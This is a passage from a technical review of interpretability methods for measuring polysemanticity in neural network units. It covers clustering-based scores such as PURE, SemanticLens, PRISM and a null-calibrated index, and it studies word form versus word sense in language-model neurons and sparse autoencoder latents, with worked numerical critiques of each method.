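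A researcher can avoid the encoder by using the network's own activations. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) represents each image by the activations of all 2,048 channels in the unit's layer. These activations describe everything the layer detects in the image, including things unrelated to the unit being scored. Dreyer and colleagues found that, for a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the pictures made similar images look different.

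PURE, an earlier method from some of the researchers behind SemanticLens, keeps only what contributed to the unit's activation. It has three steps:

1. Find the 100 test images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributed. The contribution of lower unit *i* is *a*ᵢ × ∂*A*/∂*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is its activation and ∂*A*/∂*a*ᵢ is the rate at which the scored unit's activation, *A*, changes with it.
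3. Group the images by their lists of contributions, using k-means. Each group becomes a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the virtual unit with the nearest centre.

One of PURE's examples is a unit that responds to hairy dogs and mazes. Suppose such a unit has input weights of 1, 1, 2 and 0 from four lower units that respond to fur, snouts, lattices and sky, respectively.

| Photograph | Lower activations (fur, snout, lattice, sky) | Contributions |
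|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 3, 2, 0, 5 | 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| Maze outdoors | 0, 0, 2.5, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 0 |

The unit has an activation of 5 on all three photographs. Measured by lower-layer activations, the outdoor dog is closer to the maze (a distance of 4.4) than to the indoor dog (5.0), because the outdoor dog and maze photographs both contain sky. The unit gives sky no weight, so the contributions leave it out. Measured by contributions, the two dog photographs are identical, and the maze is 6.2 away from both.

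Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers, using CLIP to measure how similar the cropped images were within and between groups. PURE's groups were tighter and further apart than groups based on the layer's activations, for every number of groups from two to five. They were almost as good as groups based on DINOv2 embeddings of the crops. However, CLIP similarity is an imperfect measure, because a method that correctly kept the windmill unit's windmills and dogs' ears together would score lower.

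PURE can also fail when many of a unit's top images come from one class. For instance, pictures of lacewings produced such similar contributions that k-means put them in one group and the remaining images in the other.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) proposes nearly the same vector for language models. A *neuron embedding* is a neuron's input vector multiplied entry by entry by the neuron's input weights. The sum of its entries, plus any bias, is the input to the neuron's activation function. In the dog-and-maze example, the contributions column also lists the neuron embeddings. When an active unit takes its input directly from the layer below, the two methods give the same vector up to a constant factor, which does not affect cosine similarity.

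Foote ran 10,000 passages of web text through GPT2-small. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. He took the first 100 instead of the strongest 100 to include more varied behaviour. He then applied agglomerative clustering to the neuron embeddings, using 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance and a distance limit of 0.5.

The median distance was 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between groups. When Foote used the neuron's input vectors without the weights, the figures were 0.31 and 0.63. Much of this separation follows from the method. If the algorithm merges groups whose average distance is below 0.5, as Foote's description suggests, the average within a group cannot exceed 0.5 and the average between any two groups cannot fall below it. The weights increase the separation, but that doesn't establish that the groups match meanings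 better. Foote relies on reading examples to establish that.

A more basic limitation of contributions is that they identify the route by which an input activates a unit, and one concept can have several routes. InceptionV1's dog-head detector has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, so its contributions would probably form two groups, although it responds to one concept. An encoder might avoid this error. The opposite error occurs if a unit copies a cat-and-car unit in the layer below. Cats and cars then activate the copy by the same route, so they form one group and the copy looks monosemantic.

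Neuron embeddings also depend on the axes used for the neuron's input vector. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1) and receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neuron embeddings equal the inputs, so their similarity is 0. If a researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees and adjusts the weights to compensate, the neuron's activations stay the same, but both embeddings become (1, 0) and their similarity is 1. The choice of axes matters less for PURE's image classifiers, where the layer below has a privileged basis, than for GPT-2, where the neurons' input vector largely lacks one.

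### How many groups to allow

SemanticLens always uses two groups, and PURE does so by default. Two groups are enough to test whether a unit is mixed, but not to measure how mixed it is. Dreyer and colleagues found units in ResNet50 that seem to have three meanings, which two groups separate badly. One of these was among five units they picked at random.

The right number of groups cannot be judged by how tight they are, because dividing inputs more finely nearly always makes groups tighter. When Dreyer and colleagues increased *k* from two to five, distances within groups fell, but distances between groups often fell too. They take this as a sign that most units are fairly monosemantic, since the extra groups were probably fragments of one concept. They also report that grouping brought a large improvement for only a few hundred of ResNet50's 2,048 units. This is hard to reconcile with their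 random sample, in which three of the five units looked polysemantic. If 300 units were polysemantic, a random sample of five would contain three or more only about once in 40 tries. Most likely, a person inspecting images counts some units as polysemantic whose mixtures are too mild to show up clearly in the distances.

O'Mahony and colleagues use the data to choose the number of groups. Agglomerative clustering produces a *dendrogram*, a tree that records the distance at which each pair of groups merged, and they cut the tree at a chosen distance to get the number. They then run k-means with that number, remove outlying images, and discard groups with fewer than five images. The average activation vector of each remaining group is its *concept vector*, a direction in the layer's activation space that is meant to represent one concept.

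They applied the method to the 100 most activating images for units in InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with a cut at 15. Unit 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, while unit 1 responds to underwater scenes, some of which contain scuba divers. The number of groups for each unit depends on the cut:

| Cut | Unit 35: apples and sports | Unit 1: underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 2 |
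| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

A cut of 20 gives the answers most people would probably choose. At 15, unit 35 gains a group of three net-like images, which the minimum size then removes, and the scuba divers become a separate concept. O'Mahony and colleagues present the adjustable cut as an advantage because a user can choose how finely to divide concepts. This is a problem for a polysemanticity score, because the same unit can count as monosemantic or polysemantic depending on the cut the user chooses.

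A cut chosen for one experiment may also be wrong for another. O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward linkage, in which the merging distance normally grows with the size of the groups. Two groups of 20 images whose centres are 4 apart merge at a distance of 17.9, so a cut at 15 keeps them separate. If each group has only ten images, they merge at 12.6, and the same cut gives one group. Collecting fewer images can therefore make a unit look monosemantic. Foote's average cosine distance doesn't have this problem.

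The minimum group size keeps out stray images but can also remove a real second concept. In one of Foote's neurons, a common behaviour outnumbers a rare one by almost 50 to 1. Among 100 examples, about two would show the rare behaviour, and a minimum of five would remove them. For unit 35, only 52 of the 100 images remained after all the filtering.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested their concept vectors by asking eight people to spot the image that didn't belong with the others. All the answers were correct. This is good evidence that each group has a consistent theme, but the test can't show whether a method has made too many groups. A group of scuba divers and a group of other underwater scenes would each pass, whether or not they should count as separate concepts.

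A researcher can use the *silhouette* to choose the number of groups, *k*, without setting a distance threshold. For each input, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which is close to 1 for an input much closer to its own group than to any other and close to 0 for one on the boundary between two groups. The researcher tries several values of *k* and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette.

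Suppose a unit responds to three concepts, with four inputs each, and inputs have a similarity of 0.8 within a concept and 0.1 between concepts. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the distances are 0.2 within a concept and 0.9 between concepts. With three groups, every input has a silhouette of (0.9 − 0.2)/0.9 = 0.78. With two groups, two of the concepts fall in the same group, and the average silhouette is 0.48. With four groups, one concept is split in half, and the average is 0.52. The average is highest with three groups, which matches the number of concepts.

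The silhouette score can't select a single group, however, because its formula uses the distance to the nearest other group. A researcher has to add a rule, such as calling a unit monosemantic if its best silhouette is below some threshold. Setting the threshold is difficult because inputs that vary continuously can score well without forming groups. If inputs lie evenly along a line, like photographs of one object taken from increasing distances, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) makes cluster quality one of three parts of its index and compares the result with randomised data.

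Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, criticise presetting the number of groups as a manual rule of thumb that limits a method's generality. Their method determines the number automatically for each unit. It also avoids rules for tracing contributions that work only in particular architectures, so it can compare convolutional networks with transformers. Automatic selection makes counts reproducible, but any such procedure still needs a criterion for when a division is worth making. Like O'Mahony and colleagues' cut, that criterion determines what is treated as one concept.

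### Turning the groups into a score

The SemanticLens polysemanticity measure adds up the embeddings in each of the two groups and compares the sums:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(*S*₁, *S*₂),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two sums. It is close to 0 if both groups point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

For the dog-and-wheel unit, the similarities were 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The sum of the six dog-face vectors has a squared length of 6 + 30 × 0.8 = 30, and the sum of the four wheel vectors has a squared length of 4 + 12 × 0.8 = 13.6. The inner product of the two sums is 24 × 0.1 = 2.4. The cosine is therefore 2.4/√(30 × 13.6) = 0.12, and the polysemanticity is 0.88.

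For the cluttered-rooms unit, every pair of inputs has a similarity of 0.427. If k-means splits its ten inputs into groups of six and four, the summed vectors of the two groups have squared lengths of 18.8 and 9.1 and an inner product of 10.2. Their cosine is 0.78, so the polysemanticity is 0.22. This measure therefore distinguishes two units that the clarity measure could not.

PURE uses the average distance between inputs in different groups minus the average distance between inputs in the same group. Embeddings of length 1 with a similarity of *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart. The dog-and-wheel unit therefore scores 1.34 − 0.63 = 0.71, and the cluttered-rooms unit scores 0. The table also includes the unit with three concepts and a nearly pure dog unit, again with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. All scores use two groups.

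| Unit | Activating inputs | Clarity | SemanticLens polysemanticity | PURE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and wheels | 6 and 4 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Cluttered rooms | 10 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Three concepts | 4, 4 and 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Dogs and one stray image | 99 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The 0.22 for cluttered rooms comes from dividing a single concept. Every pair of inputs is equally similar, so all two-way splits are equally good by the k-means criterion. A five-five split gives 0.21, while separating one input from the other nine gives 0.39, so the score depends partly on where the algorithm starts. The score from splitting one concept also shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs split 60 and 40, it would be 0.03, so scores based on different numbers of inputs are not comparable.

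More inputs don't help if the concept varies continuously. Suppose the embeddings of a unit's inputs turn steadily through 90 degrees as a dog moves from the foreground to the background. K-means cuts the range in the middle, and the average directions of the two halves are 45 degrees apart. The polysemanticity is 1 − cos 45° = 0.29, regardless of the number of photographs. A random split would give a score near 0, but k-means searches for the split that separates the inputs most.

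With three concepts, k-means has to put two of them in the same group. The PURE difference falls by almost half because the merged group contains many distant pairs. Dreyer and colleagues saw this in one of their three-meaning units, whose images were far apart overall but became only slightly closer after grouping. The SemanticLens measure falls only from 0.88 to 0.84, but it continues to fall as concepts are added. With ten equally common concepts and many inputs for each, it lies between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on the split. Both scores therefore rank a unit with many concepts as less polysemantic than a unit with two, while clarity ranks them correctly.

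The stray image has the opposite effect. K-means puts it in its own group, and since a cosine ignores the lengths of the two sums, that one image counts as much as the other 99, and the unit gets a higher polysemanticity score than the dog-and-wheel unit. This sensitivity helps find rare second meanings like the one in Foote's neuron, but a single odd photograph produces the same score. Reporting the size of the smaller group would distinguish a unit with one stray image from a unit with two common concepts.

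SemanticLens also tested the increase in clarity after grouping as a measure of polysemanticity. The dog-and-wheel unit scores 0.8 − 0.43 = 0.37, and the cluttered-rooms unit scores 0. This measure agreed less well with human judgements than the cosine between the sums did.

Foote suggests several scores based on neuron embeddings, including the number of groups and the average and largest distances between inputs. He also trained a sparse autoencoder with an added penalty on these distances. It had 512 latents and took its input from a 64-neuron layer in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

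| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between a latent's inputs | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Largest distance | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Activating test images per latent | 7 | 32 |
| Latents active on each input | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Latents that never fire | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Classification accuracy lost | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

The smaller distances are weak evidence of greater monosemanticity, because the latents were trained directly to reduce them. A latent can also have small distances without being monosemantic. If it reads from just one of the 64 neurons, all its activating inputs have neuron embeddings that point in the same direction, so the average distance is 0 even if that neuron is highly polysemantic.

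Foote interprets the latents as having come to represent broader features. One responds to lines or curves in the middle of the image and makes the network more likely to output 9, 6 or 4. This latent would be classified as polysemantic by a score based on digit classes, but it is almost perfectly monosemantic by its average distance of 0.01.

### From groups of text to descriptions

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) score units in language models by comparing written descriptions of the groups. This can correct for having too many groups, because fragments of one concept should receive similar descriptions.

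PRISM begins with *percentile sampling*. It runs a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and averages the unit's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts evenly spaced between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these averages. If the collection had a million excerpts, the sample would span the top 10,000 instead of only the top 1,000. Averaging favours units that fire often within a passage. A single activation of 10 in an otherwise silent excerpt has the same average as an activation of 0.02 on every token.

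Next, a separate model turns each excerpt into an embedding, and k-means sorts the excerpts into five groups. For each group, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations, in which the most active tokens are marked, and writes a short description of what they share.

The polysemanticity score is the clarity metric applied to the five descriptions. It is the average cosine similarity between their embeddings, so a lower score means a more polysemantic unit.

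The marked tokens matter because the embeddings represent whole excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires only on dates. Its excerpts may form groups about sport, history, business, travel and politics, but a good description of each group will mention dates, so the score will be high. If the language model describes the topics instead, the neuron will look polysemantic.

The number of groups per concept also affects the score. Suppose two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 if they refer to the same concept and 0.1 otherwise. For a neuron with two concepts, the score is 0.38 if three groups contain one concept and two contain the other, but 0.52 if the split is four and one. K-means may give a concept more groups because its texts cover more topics, which has little to do with how polysemantic the neuron is.

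Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions on about 60 units from each of four sets. For each description, Gemini wrote ten texts containing the concept. The description's score is the AUROC, which measures how well the unit's activation separates these texts from 1,000 random ones. The comparison methods, which give one description per unit, are GPT-Explain, from Bills and colleagues, for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the rest.

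| Units | Comparison method | PRISM, average description | PRISM, best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt. The fairest comparison is a separate experiment in which Kopf and colleagues varied the number of groups for GPT-2 XL. They also ran two checks with five groups. One used descriptions from other neurons, and the other described groups of random text.

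| GPT-2 XL condition | Average description | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 groups | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 5 groups (standard) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 groups | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Borrowed descriptions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Random text | 0.54 | 0.68 |

With one description each, PRISM scores 0.75 and GPT-Explain 0.64, though the confidence intervals overlap. The best of five borrowed descriptions scores 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's single genuine one, which shows how much selection alone can add. PRISM's best description still scores much higher, so its groups capture something about the neurons. But the average description gets worse as the number of groups rises, as one would expect if many groups are fragments or noise.

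The results also depend on which model writes the test texts. When Qwen3 32B wrote them instead of Gemini, the score of PRISM's best description for GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to 0.58, with a confidence interval that included chance level. PRISM still scored higher than GPT-Explain, which scored 0.54, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than their scores.

High AUROCs for several descriptions of one neuron may not mean that it responds to several concepts. Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL was on a list of possibly monosemantic neurons, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns. All three have an AUROC of at least 0.98, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts. But a neuron that fired only on "a" and "an" might produce the same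 results, because stories about personal experiences contain many of those words. Testing the personal-experience description on text without "a" or "an" would help decide between the two explanations.

Excerpts with lower activations produced worse descriptions. For the bottom three quarters of GPT-2 XL's activations, the best descriptions scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.68 for random text. Weak activations could still be meaningful, because even a perfect description of what activates a neuron weakly would produce texts that activate it weakly, and these would be hard to distinguish from random texts.

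PRISM's polysemanticity scores showed no consistent trend across layers. Gemma's latents appeared the most monosemantic, but their descriptions were also the least accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.43. This may be partly because the published formula counts a tie as a failure instead of half a success, so a sparse latent that does not activate on either set of texts would score 0. Until the descriptions are shown to fit the latents, similarity between a latent's descriptions is limited evidence that it responds to one concept. For Llama's neurons, the similarity was often close to that of randomly chosen descriptions. This could mean that the neurons are highly polysemantic or that the descriptions do not capture what the neurons do.

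In a small human study, seven people wrote their own descriptions of PRISM's groups for eight units and rated how similar the descriptions were. Their ratings broadly followed PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the average human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. For a latent in GPT-2 Small, the figures were 0.40 and 0.30. Because the participants worked from PRISM's own groups, the study supports its descriptions and similarity scores but doesn't test whether five groups were the right number or whether k-means had divided the text sensibly.

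Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of groups may miss some of a unit's concepts, and that some patterns are hard to express in words. Another weakness of methods of this kind is that they usually write each description only once. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead has several language-model agents revise the descriptions repeatedly against the neuron's recorded activations.

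## Word form and word meaning in language-model units

A neuron in a language model may respond to the word "bank" whatever it means, and so fire in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. Many scores would count this neuron as polysemantic. PRISM, for instance, would probably put the two kinds of sentence in separate groups because their topics differ. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa try to measure how much apparent polysemanticity arises this way.

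### Shared words and shared meanings

They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings. Their sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They then compared four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
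| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and "kick" |

The overlap of a pair is the cosine similarity between the activations of a layer's neurons at the two target words. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word overlapped more on average than pairs that shared only a meaning. The *lexical contribution ratio* expresses this gap as a fraction of the full range:

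*R* = (same word only − same meaning only) / (same word and meaning − neither).

For LLaMA-2-70B, the average overlap across layers was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, and *R* was 0.45. The gap between the two overlaps is 0.041, so the full range must be about 0.041/0.45 = 0.091.

Word form accounts for about 72% of the range, not 45%, if a shared word adds a fixed amount *F* to the overlap and a shared meaning adds *M*. The ratio is then *R* = (*F* − *M*)/(*F* + *M*), and word form's share is (1 + *R*)/2. A ratio of 0 would mean that the two contribute equally. Ait Hou and Hwa report that departures from this additive model are below 0.04 in every language model. That limit is almost half of LLaMA's range, so the 72% is only approximate.

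The comparison also favours word form, because two uses of "bank" share the same word, while synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym, but a version of the ratio that needs no synonyms changes similarly across the layers.

In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It is 0.71 for the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer has processed them. Ait Hou and Hwa argue from the first layer's higher ratio that the effect is not merely inherited from the input. But the first layer's ratio is only 0.02 higher, and every later layer is below 0.71. A simpler explanation is that the network starts with the word's identity and gradually adds information from the context.

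### Neurons that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa classify individual neurons by a *sense selectivity index*, the difference between a neuron's mean activations for two senses of a word divided by the standard deviation within each sense. With means of 5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the index is 3. A neuron is *sense-selective* for a word if its index is above 2. It is *sense-blind* if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. Like Jensen-Shannon separability, the index measures how well an activation identifies a category, here a word sense. In each layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons are sense-selective.

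They then trained simple classifiers on groups of neurons. The classifiers identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from selective neurons, 68.9% from random neurons and 41.9% from blind ones. They identified the word itself about equally well from every group, with around 85% accuracy. This means the blind neurons stand out because they lack information about the sense, not because they carry more information about the word than random neurons do.

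Chance could explain some of the gap in accuracy, because each sense had only about ten sentences and some had five. With five sentences per sense, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would have an index above 2, if activations are roughly Gaussian. The gap was much smaller on a separate set of 20 ambiguous nouns in Wikipedia sentences, where selective neurons reached 89.8% accuracy and blind ones reached 83.6%. Guessing the more common sense may account for some of the blind neurons' accuracy, but they may also carry some information about sense when combined.

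To test whether GPT-2 uses these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa ablated 142 neurons at a time by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. They then measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each sense.

| Neurons replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B | Gap between senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
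| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |

The neurons selective for sense B clearly matter more for that sense. The result for sense A is weaker, since replacing random neurons changed its perplexity more, though in the opposite direction. Replacing blind neurons had less effect than replacing random ones. This fits the claim that blind neurons do little to separate senses, but it is no evidence that the model depends on them to recognise words.

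### Correcting a score for word form

Ait Hou and Hwa estimate that, for neurons flagged as polysemantic by standard scores, about 57% of pairs of activating inputs share a word form. They warn that the estimate applies only to inputs with ambiguous words. It also depends on which pairs they counted. Of the roughly 134,600 pairs they built for the four conditions, 81,400 (60%) share a word by design. If the estimate uses these pairs, a neuron whose activation didn't depend on word form would give about the same figure.

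The *adjusted polysemanticity score* reduces the raw score of *form detectors*, neurons that fire steadily for a word and much less for others. The reduction is the layer's lexical contribution ratio multiplied by its average raw score. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the ratio is 0.42. If the average raw score were 0.5, the reduction would be 0.21, so a form detector with a score of 0.6 would drop to 0.39, and one with 0.8 would drop to 0.59. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the first would stop counting as polysemantic. The correction reclassifies 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers.

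The correction needs sense labels to calculate the ratio, so it can't be used on ordinary text. It is also too small under the additive model. If word form and meaning contributed equally, half of the range would come from word form, but the ratio would be 0 and there would be no correction.

A more serious problem is that a neuron can be a form detector for several words. Ait Hou and Hwa select the top 50 form detectors for each word, which gives 20,350 selections from the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 layer, or more than six words per neuron on average. A neuron that detects "bank", "kick" and "cell" may respond the same way to every sense of each word, but it still responds to three unrelated words, so lowering its score would hide real polysemanticity.

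A neuron that detects only the word "bank" is monosemantic if a word counts as a concept, and it is not evidence that the network has compressed two meanings into one unit. It is still a poor target for changing the model's predictions about lenders without affecting those about riversides. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with ROME, a method that edits a model's factual associations. Restricting the edits to neurons selective for a word's sense raised the study's measure of selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant gain.

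They also tried removing word form directly from the activations, by finding the main directions that distinguish words from their synonyms and removing the strongest 50. In GPT-2, this changed the gap between same-word and same-meaning overlap from 0.119 to −0.028. However, the published changes in the two overlaps don't match this result. A rise of 0.031 in same-word overlap and a fall of 0.116 in same-meaning overlap, as reported, would have widened the gap to 0.266. The figures are consistent if both signs are reversed.

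### Word-form latents and dense latents

Sparse autoencoders don't remove the effect. For an average ambiguous word, between 18% and 36% of the active latents are sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model. In layer 5 of GPT-2, increasing the number of latents from 32,000 to 128,000 raised the share only from 24.1% to 25.7%. Ait Hou and Hwa describe these latents as blending senses, but a latent that detects nouns or fires for nearly everything would also fire equally for both senses of "bank".

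Their main example, latent 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2, has this ambiguity. They conclude that it encodes lexical form because it is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". But it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so its activation can't identify a particular word.

Even a latent that fired at random could produce a similar count. Suppose a latent counts as sense-blind for a word if it fires on at least four of the ten sentences for each sense and has an index below 0.5. A random latent that fired on 47.5% of sentences would meet both conditions for about 53% of words, or 217 of the 407.

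*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some of these dense latents track a token's position in the text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the". All 407 test words are nouns or verbs, so a latent of the second kind could fire for both senses of most of them. Sun and colleagues found this kind mainly in the early layers of another model, Gemma 2 2B, and could explain fewer than half of that model's dense latents. It is therefore uncertain what latent 5132 represents, but it fits the description of a dense latent at least as well as that of a word-form detector.

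Word-form detectors exist, although estimates of how common they are differ widely. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for latents where one complete word makes up at least 60% of the 20 most activating tokens and the second-highest activation is at least 30% below the highest. They found 364 such latents across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, 91% of them in the first layer. This may be an undercount, because a latent whose two highest activations are both for "bank" and nearly equal fails the test even though it detects the word very consistently.

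In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) use a looser criterion and get a much higher figure, estimating that 35% to 45% of the latents in a widely used set of GPT-2 autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens. In layer 8, 76% of latents respond to at least one token presented without context. These results support the broader claim that many latents depend on word form, even if latent 5132 is a poor example.

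Autoencoders may favour surface-level features because they learn to reconstruct the activations of one token at a time, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues. Dooms and Wilhelm address this by giving the autoencoder a separate learned vector for each token, so that its latents no longer have to represent the word itself. With this change, fewer than 5% of latents respond strongly to any single token. The method needs no sense labels, but it requires training a new autoencoder and can't correct the scores of existing units.

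### Testing autoencoders with ambiguous words

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use ambiguous words to evaluate whole autoencoders. Their test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, and the word has the same meaning in half of the pairs. For each sentence, they find the latent with the highest activation at the shared word. This top latent should be the same if the meanings match and different if they don't. For example, the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth should have different top latents.

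| Model | Same top latent, same meaning | Same top latent, different meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For Pythia and Gemma, whether two sentences have the same top latent is almost unrelated to whether the word has the same meaning in both. GPT-2's autoencoder does better, but still has the same top latent for most pairs with different meanings. In a separate comparison of GPT-2's layers, Minegishi and colleagues found that different meanings were more likely to have different top latents from about the sixth layer on. This is broadly consistent with the falling lexical contribution ratio.

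A low PS-Eval score doesn't prove that an autoencoder's latents are polysemantic. It might have one latent for the word "bank" and two weaker ones for finance and rivers. All three are monosemantic, and together they distinguish the two senses. But if the "bank" latent is always the strongest, PS-Eval counts every pair with different meanings as a failure. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may not represent the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the full set of activations instead.

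The choice of summary statistic can also change which autoencoder looks best. Minegishi and colleagues compare activation functions by F1 and rank ReLU first, followed by JumpReLU and TopK. An autoencoder with the same top latent for every input would get an F1 of 0.67, because it would be right about every pair with matching meanings. One JumpReLU autoencoder gets exactly this score, with an accuracy of about 50%. A TopK autoencoder has a slightly lower F1, 0.655, but its precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 67%. JumpReLU therefore ranks above TopK partly because an autoencoder can get a high F1 even if its top latent rarely changes.

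Both sentences in a PS-Eval pair always contain the same word, so the test can't distinguish a word-form latent from a dense latent that is strongest for every word. Adding the different-word pairs from Ait Hou and Hwa's design would separate them. A "bank" latent would be strongest for both uses of "bank" but not for "kick", while the dense latent would be strongest for all three.

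## Checking scores against chance, known answers and human judgement

K-means divides even a random set of photographs into groups, and some of those groups will look tidy. A score therefore needs a *chance baseline*, the value it would have if the unit lacked the structure the score is meant to detect. Beating chance is only weak evidence that a score works, so researchers also test scores on units whose concepts they already know and ask people to judge the same images.

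### The Polysemanticity Index

Manan Gupta and Dhruv Kumar built a comparison with chance into their score, the Polysemanticity Index, which they introduce in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a channel of ResNet50 and embed them with CLIP. They then run k-means with two, three, four and five groups and keep the number with the highest average silhouette. Three scores describe the resulting groups:

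- *Cluster quality* is the average silhouette, or 0 if that is negative.
- *Label agreement* measures how well the groups match the class labels of the images. It is the normalised mutual information, 2*I*/(*H*₁ + *H*₂), where *I* is the information that group and class share, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are their entropies. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if group and class are independent.
- *Text distinctness* measures how clearly each group matches one phrase. For each group, Gupta and Kumar compare the average embedding with 1,602 phrases and subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. They then average this gap over the groups.

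They compare each score with 20 randomised versions of itself. Subtracting the average of the randomised versions from the score and dividing by their standard deviation gives a z-score, which the function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts to a number between 0 and 1. The index is the product of the three numbers.

A z-score of 0 becomes 0.5, so a unit at chance level on all three scores has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. A unit with z-scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 has an index of 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.62 = 0.40.

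The product can give a high index to a unit without strong evidence on every score, so it is more lenient than the logical AND that Gupta and Kumar describe. A unit with z-scores of 10, 10 and 0 has an index of 0.50, higher than the 0.40 in the example, although one of its scores is no better than chance.

The index also reflects confidence that some structure exists, not the number of concepts. It barely distinguishes a z-score of 5, which becomes 0.993, from a z-score of 50, which becomes almost exactly 1. Collecting more patches would usually raise the z-scores of a mildly mixed unit, because the randomised scores would vary less.

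Text distinctness has a separate problem because its formula never compares one group with another. Suppose a unit's dog group has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.26 to "wolf", while its wheel group has 0.28 to "wheel" and 0.27 to "tyre". The gaps are 0.04 and 0.01, so the score is 0.025. If k-means splits a monosemantic dog unit into two groups that both match "dog" at 0.30 and "wolf" at 0.26, the score is 0.04. The monosemantic unit scores higher because the gap between "dog" and "wolf" is larger than the gap between "wheel" and "tyre".

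The phrases may also narrow the gap. Gupta and Kumar built them from 267 concepts and six sentence templates, so a group's two best matches could be the same concept in two templates.

### Which baselines remove the right structure

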